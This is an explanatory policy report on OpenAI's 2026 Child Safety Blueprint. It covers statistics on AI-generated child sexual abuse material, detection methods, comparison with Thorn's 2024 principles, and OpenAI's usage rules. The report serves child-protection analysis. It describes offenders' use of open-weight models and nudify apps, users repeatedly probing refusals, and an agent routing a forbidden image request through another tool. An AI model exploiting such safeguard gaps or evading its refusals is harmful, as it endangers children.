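# Safety-by-design safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material in OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint

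## What is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and what is OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image, video or other content that shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model, which is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. On 8 April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the Child Safety Blueprint, a set of policy recommendations on the problem. One of its three parts concerns safety by design, which means building protections into a product from the start instead of adding them after harm occurs.

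### Forms of the material, and the harm it does

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it, defines AI-generated CSAM in *Harm without limits* (2026) as images or video of child sexual abuse created partly or entirely with generative AI. Some of this material is wholly synthetic and shows a child who does not exist. Other material starts from a picture of a real child. The picture may be innocent, such as a portrait from a social media page, which an offender puts through a "nudify" app (software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude). It may also be an old abuse image of a known victim, from which the offender generates new and often more extreme scenes.

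Text is the form whose status is least settled. When a chatbot plays a child in a sexual conversation, the content sexualises a child and so falls under the broad definition above, even though there is no image. But the IWF can classify only photographs and realistic imitations of them, so its statistics exclude text. Under US federal law, according to the IWF, prosecutors can use the CSAM statutes when an AI-generated image depicts a real child, but must use obscenity law when the image is entirely synthetic.

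AI-generated CSAM plainly harms the real children it depicts. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives companies' reports of CSAM, counts on its page *Generative AI* more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, many of them victimised by someone they knew. Classmates use nudify apps on each other. Blackmailers who fail to get a nude picture from a child fabricate one and threaten to spread it. A study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which the IWF cites, found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual images within a year. For survivors of earlier abuse, new images prolong the harm. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse was recorded lived in constant fear of being recognised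 by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already happened.

Wholly synthetic images are a harder case, and some people have argued that they have no victim and might even serve as a safe substitute. The IWF answers that offenders routinely train models on photographs of real abuse, so an image that depicts no real person may still derive from a real child's abuse. It also argues that viewing the material encourages contact offending, but its evidence for this is weaker. It relies on surveys by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in one of which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking direct contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it. These answers are self-reported, concern CSAM in general, and cannot show whether the viewing led to the desire or followed from it. However, the IWF knows of no evidence for the substitution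 theory.

Synthetic images also hinder efforts to rescue children. An investigator who receives an unfamiliar picture has to decide whether it shows a real child who needs help. Mistaking a photograph for a synthetic image leaves a child in danger, while the opposite mistake makes officers spend days looking for someone who does not exist. The fakes are now so realistic that IWF analysts can sometimes recognise one only because they know the victim and know that the event in the picture never happened. Defendants may also claim that genuine evidence is fake, though the IWF describes such arguments as limited so far.

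### Reporting and detection

US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it, and they do so through NCMEC's CyberTipline, which has run since 1998. For example, if a company notices that a user has uploaded an abuse photograph to its chatbot, it sends NCMEC the file and the account details. NCMEC's analysts then sort the reports. They might review a reported video, label the type of content and the child's apparent age, and alert the police at once if the abuse seems to be ongoing.

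Hash matching, the oldest automatic detection method, compares a file's digital fingerprint (its hash) with the fingerprints of known CSAM. If someone uploads a photograph that NCMEC has already catalogued, the fingerprints match and the company can block the file without anyone having to look at it again. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies, and at the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Hash matching works for pictures that circulate for decades, but it is of little use against a newly generated image, because nobody has catalogued it yet.

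For new material companies need a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text or image is to belong to a category. It might give an unfamiliar upload a score of 0.97 for sexual content involving a child, and the company might send everything above 0.9 to a human reviewer. Two numbers describe how well this works:

- Recall is the share of truly violating items that the detector catches. If 100 of a day's uploads are abusive and it flags 90 of those, recall is 90%.
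- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the rule. If it flags 120 uploads in all and 90 of them are abusive, precision is 75%.

When setting a detection threshold, a company can usually trade missed abuse against false alarms. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches more abuse but also flags more innocent family photographs from the beach.

Classifiers, hash matching, account monitoring and human review are system-level safeguards, which sit around the model. Model-level safeguards are inside the model. For example, in earlier safety-by-design commitments, OpenAI agreed to detect and remove CSAM from its training data, which is a model-level measure, and to respond to abusive content and conduct once a model is in use, which is a system-level one. Training a model to refuse a request is also a model-level safeguard, while a filter that stops the request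 before it reaches the model is a system-level one.

The distinction matters because system-level safeguards work only where the company runs the system. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model and run it on a home computer, where the developer's filters do not apply. The IWF reports that offenders prefer such models, and some dark web forums advise members against cloud services because the operator might trace them.

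### The scale of the problem

NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC has published two totals for 2025. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million, but more than 1.1 million of those came from one company, Amazon AI Services, which had found possible CSAM in datasets for training AI. The Amazon reports contained no information about an offender or a victim that anyone could act on. The August 2026 version of NCMEC's *Generative AI* page gives a total of more than 400,000, which matches the larger figure minus the Amazon reports. The page divides these reports as follows.

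| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, without text prompts | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 200,000+ |

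The second, third and fourth rows are the ones relevant to safeguards. They add up to 182,000, NCMEC's figure for offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-generated CSAM. By far the largest group is people who already had an abuse file and put it into an AI tool. For half of the 400,000 reports, what the AI did is unknown.

Report counts measure what companies detect and choose or are required to send, and they rise when companies look harder, so the increase from 67,000 to 400,000 does not show that abuse rose sixfold. Just over 300 companies reported anything to the CyberTipline in 2025, and five of them supplied more than three quarters of all 21.3 million reports. One company's new scanning programme can therefore greatly change the yearly total, as Amazon's did. Changes in the law can also raise the count. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025, and NCMEC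 attributes much of this to the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to report trafficking for the first time. One offender can also be the subject of several reports. OpenAI explains in its child safety figures for early 2025 that it may file several reports on the same user or piece of content, and that its count includes supplements to earlier reports.

Company reports also undercount AI-generated material. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark a file as AI-generated on the CyberTipline form. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC staff had classified more than 158,000 as AI-generated. Companies had therefore submitted a great deal of AI-generated material without marking it, or without knowing it was AI-generated.

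The IWF instead counts images and videos that meet the UK's legal definition, which its analysts find through their own searches and tips from the public. They assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated items in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell from roughly 7,000 to roughly 4,600. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2026 figure excludes video, so it isn't comparable with the 8,029 total for 2025.

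Reports from children have also gone up. Report Remove, a helpline that the IWF runs with the British counselling service Childline, received 397 reports from under-18s of suspected fake or manipulated sexual images in all of 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). These numbers are small, but they come from the victims and depend less on how thoroughly companies scan for such images, though they also depend on how many children know about the helpline.

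The IWF's totals are probably too low. Its analysts record an item as AI-generated only when they have some sign of it, such as a visible mistake in the image, a statement from the victim or a note from its maker (Euronews, *Infinite violations*, 2026). Visible mistakes are disappearing, and the analysts cannot see material on private computers and encrypted networks. Still, AI-generated items remain a small share of all the CSAM that the IWF deals with.

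In *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* (2026), eWeek repeated from TechCrunch that the IWF had detected more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse content in the first half of 2025, up 14%. This looks like a garbled version of the 8,029 images and videos, which cover the full year and also rose 14%. According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), 491 IWF reports contained realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193. The IWF's data for 2025 therefore show a 14% rise in files and a 154% rise in reports.

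### The blueprint

The blueprint, titled *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), is eleven pages long. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) dates its publication to 8 April, about a week after NCMEC released its first figures for 2025. In the blueprint, OpenAI does not estimate how much AI-generated CSAM there is or describe how its own products work. It addresses the recommendations mainly to US states and to "providers", the companies that run online services and AI systems, with a few requests to federal policymakers.

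OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, names several outside parties that gave feedback on the text: NCMEC, Thorn (a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse), the Attorney General Alliance (an association of attorneys general), and the co-chairs of the Alliance's AI task force, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. All but Thorn also contributed forewords, and Jackson and Brown included a reservation about voluntary frameworks in theirs. These reviewers are well informed but have ties to OpenAI, which is the industry co-chair of the task force and works regularly with NCMEC and Thorn.

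OpenAI groups its recommendations into three "priority areas". The first is state law. OpenAI wants every state to explicitly prohibit AI-generated and digitally altered CSAM, as 45 had done by August 2025, and to criminalise attempts to produce it even when a safeguard blocks the result. It also asks for a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that detect, report and test for such material in good faith. At present, a company that tests its own model for weaknesses by trying to make it produce CSAM may worry about breaking the law.

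The second area is the quality of reports to the CyberTipline. OpenAI recommends that providers state who did what, where and when, include the prompt and the file where they have them, and mark whether the content appears to be AI-generated. It also recommends that they combine related files into one report and have a person review what the software flags before it goes to NCMEC. If providers followed this advice, the number of reports might well fall even as the reports became more useful, which is one more reason not to treat the yearly totals as a measure of abuse.

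The third area, "Safety-by-Design", takes up about one page and contains five short recommendations to AI companies. They cover detecting attempts, refusing requests, human oversight, labelling synthetic content and continuous monitoring.

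## Which safeguards does the blueprint recommend, and which does it leave out?

Each of the five safety-by-design recommendations is only a sentence or two long. OpenAI intends them to interrupt exploitation attempts before harm occurs and to give investigators better information when an attempt does happen. The recommendations leave most engineering choices open, so two companies could follow all five and have very different protections.

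### Attempt and intent detection

OpenAI wants AI systems to detect and respond to two signs that someone is trying to exploit a child: "high-risk prompts" and suspicious "behavioral patterns", such as repeated probing of a safeguard. A company needs a classifier that scores each request as it arrives to detect high-risk prompts, and it also needs a record of the user's earlier activity to detect patterns. If someone makes a prohibited request, gets a refusal and keeps sending variations for an hour, a classifier that scores each message separately treats every attempt as if it were the first. To detect the pattern, the company has to store the refusals with the account and run a rule or a second model over the whole history.

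The blueprint does not define a high-risk prompt or specify how many attempts make a pattern or how far back a company should look. These choices determine which users are flagged. A novelist, a survivor writing about their own abuse and a teacher preparing a lesson on grooming may all send messages that resemble an offender's, and may rephrase them after a refusal, as people do when software misunderstands them. The blueprint also sets no limit on false alarms and no period after which a company should delete the history. A mistake could have serious consequences for the user, because OpenAI also wants states to criminalise attempts and expects such laws to support action against people who repeatedly test safeguards. A company's log of refusals could then become evidence in a prosecution.

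The word "prompts" is also ambiguous, so a company that scanned only text could claim to follow the recommendation. In NCMEC's figures for 2025, by far the largest group of offenders applied AI to an existing CSAM file without any text prompt, which a text classifier can't detect. Hash matching would catch the files that NCMEC has already catalogued, but OpenAI mentions hashes only as information to include in reports. "Prompts" could also cover uploaded files, and OpenAI's own practice fits that reading. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual progress report on the large AI companies, records that OpenAI told Thorn it scans uploaded images and videos for both known and new CSAM.

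### Refusal and intervention controls

The Child Safety Blueprint recommends that systems refuse prohibited requests and also intervene when a user's behaviour indicates exploitative intent. It names three interventions without explaining them: friction, throttling and escalation. Friction usually means slowing the user down or making them think again, such as with a warning they have to dismiss. Throttling limits how many requests an account can send in a given time. Escalation could mean passing the case to a human reviewer or imposing a heavier penalty.

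Refusal requires a model trained to refuse, a filter in front of it, or both. Intervention requires a set of escalating consequences and a record of which ones each user has already faced. OpenAI does not specify whether a first attempt should lead to a warning or an immediate ban, or whether a banned user can appeal. It also does not specify whether "prohibited" means prohibited by law or by the company's own rules, which may be stricter. Although OpenAI calls the prevention of prohibited outputs "frontline protection", it does not explicitly recommend checking the model's outputs before users see them. Such a check can stop an abusive image even when the request looked harmless, whereas a refusal depends on recognising the request as abusive.

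OpenAI later specified some of these graduated responses for its own product. In November 2026 it announced warnings in ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abusive material and point the user towards help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents these measures as building on the blueprint. They give "friction" a concrete meaning, but other companies can still choose a much weaker one.

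### Human oversight for high-risk cases

OpenAI recommends human oversight for "high-confidence or high-impact cases". To provide it, a company would need a queue for flagged material, secure software for viewing it, and trained reviewers who can decide whether to dismiss a case, restrict an account or file a report.

The blueprint probably emphasizes reviewing high-confidence cases because they are the most likely to become reports, and a wrong report puts an innocent person under suspicion of a serious crime. But a reviewer is most useful where the software is unsure, and OpenAI does not say what should happen to those cases. A company could review them later or drop them.

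Human review of flagged items reduces false positives, as OpenAI says, but this improves only precision, not recall. In the earlier example, 100 of the day's uploads are abusive and the software flags 120 items, of which 90 are truly abusive. Perfect reviewers would discard the 30 false alarms, raising precision from 75% to 100%. Recall would stay at 90%, because the ten abusive items that the software missed never reach a reviewer. To find out about those, a company must have people check a sample of the material that the software did not flag, which OpenAI does not recommend.

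In the blueprint's second priority area, on reporting, OpenAI also asks providers to use "audited AI systems" to find signs of child sexualisation or exploitation, and to have people review the flags before the provider escalates or reports anything. This call for human review is broader than the one in the safeguards section because it covers every report, not just the high-confidence or high-impact ones. Software may also sort the queue so that reviewers see cases of ongoing abuse or imminent harm first.

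OpenAI comes closest to recommending a check on how well a company's detection works when it calls for abuse-detection software to be "audited". It does not specify who should carry out the audit, what the audit should measure or whether anyone outside the company should see the result, so an internal review by the team that built the classifier might qualify. A company could also satisfy the recommendation without anyone auditing the model that generates images, because it applies to the detection software.

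### A three-way label for synthetic content

Where feasible, OpenAI wants providers to label relevant material as "GenAI confirmed or high confidence", "Suspected GenAI" or "Unknown". The label is meant to help investigators decide which cases to take first and to support statistics on new trends. It is not a watermark or a notice to the public. OpenAI also wants CyberTipline reports to include a rating on a nearly identical scale.

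A company can apply the label with certainty when its own system made the image and it has kept the record. For a file from elsewhere, it has to rely on information embedded in the file or on a classifier's estimate. OpenAI covers both situations with a single label for "confirmed" and "high confidence" cases, and it sets no threshold between high confidence and suspicion. Two companies may therefore label the same kind of file differently, which would make their labels unreliable to compare.

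The scale also has no label for a photograph that the company believes to be genuine. That photograph would go under "Unknown", with files whose origin nobody has examined, even though it may show a child in immediate danger. The scale also doesn't separate a picture of a child who does not exist from an innocent photograph of a real child that someone has altered with AI. Both would count as confirmed AI content, but only the altered photograph leads to an identifiable victim. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), which describes lessons from the first year of its work with AI companies, recommends dividing content into AI-generated, AI-manipulated and unaltered. A report could usefully include both Thorn's categories, which describe what happened to the picture, and OpenAI's, which describe how sure the company is.

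Better labels will not help much if companies cannot recognise synthetic images or do not try. So far, companies have marked far fewer files as AI-generated than NCMEC's staff have identified. OpenAI's November 2026 release addresses this problem more directly than the blueprint does. It includes an image classifier, free to vetted organisations, that gives a separate signal when CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI told Newsroom America that no other widely available classifier gives such a signal.

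### Continuous monitoring

Finally, OpenAI recommends that providers keep evaluating new patterns of misuse and adapt their safeguards, with feedback from "trusted partners where appropriate". To do this, a company would need staff who follow offenders' methods, a way for reviewers to tell engineers what they are seeing, and tests to show whether an updated safeguard still works. OpenAI mentions none of these. It also doesn't say how often providers should carry out the evaluations or which events, such as the release of a new model, should trigger one. In its closing remarks, it calls periodic evaluation of "prevention effectiveness" essential, but again doesn't say how to measure effectiveness or who should evaluate it.

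Red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, is an obvious way to find its weaknesses. OpenAI mentions it only in the parts of the blueprint about the law, where it asks for legal protection for testers. It does not recommend that companies carry out such tests.

### The 2024 Safety by Design principles

OpenAI had accepted a more detailed set of commitments two years earlier. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is a 50-page guide that Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human, an organisation concerned with technology's effects on society, and seven companies. It contains nine principles, three each for a model's development, deployment and maintenance. The guide groups 23 recommended mitigations, or specific measures, under these principles. Thorn estimates whether each mitigation would have a "significant" or "incremental" impact, and states which kinds of company it applies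 to and whether it suits closed models, open models or both.

For the development stage, when a company builds and trains the model, Thorn recommends that developers avoid data sources known to contain CSAM, search the remaining data for it, and remove and report what they find. Developers of open models should also keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, because a model can combine the two even if it learned them separately. Developers should red-team the model throughout development and again whenever an update makes it more capable in a relevant way. If a request produced abusive content, Thorn's test of success is whether the next version of the model is less able to produce it in response to the same request.

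The other major development measure is content provenance, a record of where a file came from. Thorn wants every generated image or video to carry a sign of the model that made it by default, and wants hotlines such as NCMEC to have any tool needed to read it. A developer can attach a description to the file, which may include the prompt and the source pictures, or hide a watermark in the image, which usually shows only whether a particular tool made it. Offenders may try to remove either, so Thorn suggests combining them. The two remaining development measures, which Thorn rates as incremental, are written policies for staff and a clear ban on abusive use by customers.

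Deployment begins when people outside the development team can use the model. Companies that run a closed model should check both requests and outputs for abusive content, act against violators, and let users report problems. Thorn extends enforcement to the model itself. For example, if a prompt has led to abusive output, the company might add a filter rule that blocks the prompt and its variants.

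Thorn also recommends assessing each image or video model before anyone gets access to it, and the result determines what the company may do with the model:

- Category 1 models cannot generate CSAM, so the assessment gives no reason to hold them back.
- Category 2a models can do so when a user explicitly asks, and category 2b models can do so even without such a request. A company should not host either kind until it has added protections. If it cannot fix the model, it should offer it only on its own servers, where filters apply and nobody can download the weights.
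- Category 2c models have been optimised to produce CSAM, and no company should host them.

This is a real release rule because a model can fail it. Thorn rates the remaining deployment measures as incremental: warning people who seek CSAM, releasing to small groups first, and including a child safety section in the model card, a short public document about the model. Thorn's sample questions for that section cover whether the developer has carried out red teaming or included a provenance mechanism, and a developer who answers no has to explain why.

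Maintenance covers what companies do once models are in circulation. Thorn recommends that search engines remove nudify services from their results. Platforms that host models should assess the ones they already offer and delete any whose digital fingerprint matches a known abuse model. Companies should mark AI-generated files in their reports to NCMEC and confirm that their protections still work for each new model. Thorn also recommends watching public sources and dark web discussions for signs of misuse, and investing in techniques that make ordinary photographs harder to manipulate.

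OpenAI (2024) announced on 23 April that it was adopting the principles, along with other AI companies, and promised yearly progress updates. But its shorter restatement of the principles left out some of their substance. It replaced Thorn's principle on provenance with a promise to "deploy solutions to address adversarial misuse", which could cover almost any measure. The principle on responsible hosting, which covers testing before release, is missing from the deployment list, although OpenAI promises in the introductory line to release models only after evaluating them for child safety. Thorn wanted companies to remove abusive models and nudify services from their platforms and search results, whereas OpenAI promised to remove newly generated CSAM from its own platform.

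OpenAI later reported to Thorn under all nine original principles. Among other things, it told Portnoff and Simpson that it attaches provenance data to everything its products generate and blocks known abuse sites and nudify services in ChatGPT's search function. It therefore accounted for the missing items, at least briefly, despite the looser wording of 2024.

### How the two documents compare

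The table sets the main measures side by side. The right-hand column covers the blueprint's safety-by-design section unless it says otherwise.

| Stage and subject | Thorn, 2024 | OpenAI's blueprint, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop: training data | Avoid risky sources; find, remove and report CSAM | Nothing |
| Develop: red teaming | Throughout development, with fixes after each round | Nothing here; legal protection for testers elsewhere |
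| Develop: provenance | A sign of origin in every image and video | Nothing |
| Deploy: release decision | Assess first; hold back or restrict models that fail | Nothing |
| Deploy: requests and outputs | Check both | Detect high-risk prompts and behaviour; refuse prohibited requests |
| Deploy: repeated misuse | Warnings and enforcement | Friction, throttling and escalation |
| Deploy: documentation | Child safety section in the model card | Nothing |
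| Maintain: reports to NCMEC | Mark AI-generated files | Three-way label; human review before reporting (second priority area) |
| Maintain: harmful tools | Remove abusive models and nudify services | Nothing |
| Maintain: updating | Recheck protections for each new model | Monitor misuse and adapt |

Almost everything in the blueprint's safeguards section belongs to the deployment and maintenance stages, when a model is already running and somebody is trying to misuse it. For these stages, OpenAI adds to the 2024 guide. It pays more attention to a user's behaviour over time, while Thorn mostly discusses individual inputs and outputs. It also recommends human review in its own right, whereas Thorn mentions it as a remedy for false alarms. Its label lets a company say it is uncertain about a file's origin, which a simple AI-generated mark does not.

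The gap on open-weight models is the most important because offenders prefer models they can run themselves. Throttling, account histories and human review do not work on a downloaded model, and the user may be able to remove its built-in protections by further training. A developer can still act before release by cleaning the training data, testing the model or deciding not to release the weights, but OpenAI leaves these stages out. The gap is relevant to OpenAI's own work, since Thorn listed the company in 2024 among developers of both open and closed technology. Thorn has since argued that companies releasing open weights must apply the same data cleaning, misuse testing and user reporting as they do for closed systems.

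Omitting provenance also weakens one of OpenAI's own recommendations. If generated images carried a durable sign of their origin, a company that received one from elsewhere could label it as confirmed AI content. Without such a sign, the company has to guess or choose "Unknown". Provenance is far from a complete solution. Thorn reports that simple embedded data is too easy to strip and that hardly any open-source releases include provenance. But these weaknesses are reasons for OpenAI to recommend better marks rather than leave provenance out.

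Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Thorn's guide sets a target for what share of attempts a filter should catch or how quickly a reviewer should respond, so they differ less on numerical targets than the table might suggest. Thorn treats recall and precision as variables for each company to set. Its guide lists public transparency reports and independent audits only as "further opportunities", a heading for measures that Thorn considered immature or too demanding for smaller organisations. However, the 2024 signatories separately agreed to report their progress, whereas the blueprint does not recommend public reporting by the providers it addresses.

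### Two readings of the omissions

Read charitably, the blueprint is a short policy paper that supplements earlier commitments. OpenAI wrote it largely for state lawmakers, who cannot do much with advice on dataset filtering, and only about a page covers safeguards. OpenAI had already promised in 2024 to clean its training data and stress-test its models, and the blueprint does not withdraw those promises. By October 2025, it had told Portnoff and Simpson that it was doing both. Thorn, which led the work on the 2024 principles, also gave feedback on the blueprint, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have overlooked those principles.

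This reading fits OpenAI better than it fits other companies or lawmakers. OpenAI does not mention the 2024 principles in the blueprint or in its launch announcement, where it says the industry needs stronger shared standards. A company that never signed the principles would find no advice on training data or release decisions in the blueprint, and a lawmaker who used it as a checklist would miss both subjects.

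On the critical reading, OpenAI left out the safeguards that outsiders could check. Anyone with the right tool can test whether an image contains a watermark, and a regulator can ask for the assessment a company made before releasing a model. By contrast, almost any large AI company could claim to "respond to high-risk prompts" or to adapt to new misuse. In their foreword to the blueprint, state attorneys general Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown welcomed it but made a similar point. They wrote that the strength of a voluntary framework depends on "the specificity of its commitments" and on the industry's willingness to be held accountable.

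The children's advocacy group Fairplay criticized the blueprint more harshly on the day it was published. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), its director Josh Golin called the blueprint a set of "half-measures" and said that other large technology companies had made similar promises and not kept them. Most of the harms he listed, such as emotional attachment to chatbots and suicide, lie outside the blueprint's subject, but sexual roleplay between minors and chatbots posing as adults is closer to it. The safeguards section concentrates on users who set out to exploit children and contains no separate advice on protecting a child who is using the product. Golin offers no evidence about OpenAI's own record on CSAM, so his doubts are a reason to look for proof that OpenAI follows through, but they do not show that the safeguards fail.

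The critical reading does not fit every omission. Outsiders cannot easily verify that a training dataset is clean, because companies keep their data secret and the law restricts who may handle CSAM. One measure the blueprint does include is fairly easy to check, because NCMEC can count how many reports carry an origin label and compare the labels with its own analysts' findings. But the critics are right about release tests, provenance and public reporting, where OpenAI had seen a precise recommendation.

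OpenAI's progress reporting also gives the critics some support. In its survey, Thorn asked companies for figures as well as descriptions. Anthropic told Portnoff and Simpson that it had stress-tested all its models for these risks and had detected 859 instances of CSAM in users' inputs. Google said that it had written more than 19,000 test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. OpenAI described a wide range of safeguards but gave no such figures, except by pointing to published results for a classifier that recognises minors. It described how it cleans training data in one sentence. Thorn also published an analysis of what four smaller companies had yet to do, but did not publish one for OpenAI. Thorn did not audit any company's answers, so all the figures are self-reported.

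On 16 November 2026, OpenAI showed that it can publish more by releasing a model card for its new CSAM image classifier, with sections on test results, performance across demographic groups and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the release in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* as rare in a field where platforms have relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers. The card covers a detection tool, so it does not show how often OpenAI's own generators can produce abuse images. But it weakens the argument that performance figures are too sensitive to publish. OpenAI could revise the blueprint to ask other providers for the same kind of evidence.

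## What do OpenAI's usage rules forbid users and developers to do?

OpenAI's prohibitions are in documents separate from the blueprint, with different dates. Neither the blueprint nor its launch announcement contains a new usage policy specifying which requests are prohibited.

Some press coverage did not clearly separate OpenAI's rules against CSAM from its rules for teenage users. Dataconomy, a technology news site, linked the blueprint to earlier work in which OpenAI had "updated guidelines" to prevent inappropriate content for users under 18. That description best fits the principles for teenage users that OpenAI added in December 2025 to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The rules against CSAM are older and apply to users of every age.

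| Rules | Whose behaviour they govern | Latest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | Users and developers | 29 October 2025; 20 November 2026 |
| Model Spec | OpenAI's models | December 2025 (principles for under-18s); 29 October 2026 (reorganisation) |
| Developer guidance on CSAM | Developers, mostly as advice | Released 16 November 2026 |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) applied when the blueprint came out in April 2026. The company's changelog has no entry between October 2025 and October 2026, so the blueprint did not change what users may do.

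### What the usage policies prohibit

Under the current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), nobody may use the company's services to cause, support or encourage the sexual abuse, exploitation or sexualisation of anyone under 18. OpenAI specifically bans:

- CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated"
- grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them), sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and other abusive conduct
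- sexualising children
- any other use or behaviour that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of children

The first ban covers more than making new images. For example, someone who uploads an existing abuse photograph and asks ChatGPT to describe it breaks the rule. The ban on grooming can apply to text with nothing sexual in it, such as a friendly message that an adult plans to send to a child.

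In *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), OpenAI calls its child safety changes a clarification, which seems fair. The list of prohibitions in OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) already included CSAM, grooming and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", alongside rules on dieting advice and dangerous challenges. The new version separates the rules on sexual abuse from those on teenagers' use of the products and names sextortion, which the 2025 list did not.

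OpenAI bans everyone from sexualising children, and this covers an adult who asks a chatbot to play a child in a sexual scene. A developer who skims the list might miss this, because OpenAI put the roleplay ban under the heading about teenagers' use, where it could seem to apply only to underage users.

OpenAI also bans non-consensual intimate content whatever the victim's age, so it can refuse a request to "nudify" a photograph without first working out whether the person in it is under 18.

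### How the rules treat fiction

OpenAI's usage rules apply to fiction and roleplay. In its 2025 statement, the company described two kinds of violation. Some users tried to draw its models into sexual roleplay while uploading CSAM as part of the plot, and others asked for stories that put minors in sexually inappropriate or abusive situations.

The rules are less clear about serious fiction. Taken literally, a ban on stories that put minors in abusive situations would cover a novel about a girl who survives abuse by her stepfather. But elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI describes its concern as content apparently intended to fulfil sexual fantasies about minors, and the usage policies prohibit "sexualizing" children, rather than any mention of abuse. On this narrower reading, the novelist could get help with a chapter about the trial but not with a scene that presents the abuse sexually.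 OpenAI probably means the narrower rule, but neither document specifies which fiction is allowed.

### The matching rule in the Model Spec

The usage policies set out what people may do, whereas the Model Spec describes what the model should do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Someone who asks for CSAM violates the usage policies even if the model refuses, and if the model complies, it also departs from the Spec.

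The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that sexual content involving minors was the only category OpenAI prohibited outright in the 2025 version of the Model Spec. The prohibition also covered transforming material that the user supplies, so a model should refuse to translate or summarise such a text as well as to write one. This rule was unusually strict for the document. When OpenAI announced that version, it embraced the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

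The Spec also ranks instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers can direct the model within them, and users can direct it within whatever the developer allows. A developer therefore can't remove the ban by telling the model that an app is for adult fiction.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is harm minimisation, which includes respecting "firm safety boundaries", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also changed some default behaviours and retired much of its style guidance, so it is reasonable to ask whether the ban is still in place.

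The Model Spec's rule on minors almost certainly survived the update. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found the "red line" principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. These findings concern the Spec's structure, not the exact wording of the rule on minors. But the usage policies that took effect three weeks later still ban all sexualisation of children, and it would be strange for OpenAI to train its models to produce what it forbids users to request.

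One addition may even strengthen the rule. Mowshowitz notes a new instruction that the model should not get round a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. For example, an AI agent that can operate other software should not ask another company's image generator to make an abusive image that the agent must not make itself.

### Rules that protect young users

The under-18 principles have a different purpose. OpenAI added them in December 2025, as CW Pakistan's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec With Stricter Teen Safety Rules And Boundaries* (2025) reported. The four commitments are to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. OpenAI describes the principles as consistent with its Teen Safety Blueprint, which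 is a separate document from the Child Safety Blueprint.

These rules depend on who is using the product, while the CSAM rules depend on what the person asks for or does. For example, if a 16-year-old asks for an explicit love scene between two adults, the model should refuse because of the user's age, although it might write the scene for an adult user. If the characters are 16, it should refuse no matter who asks.

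If OpenAI mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager may lose the extra protections for minors, but the ban on CSAM still applies because it doesn't depend on the user's age.

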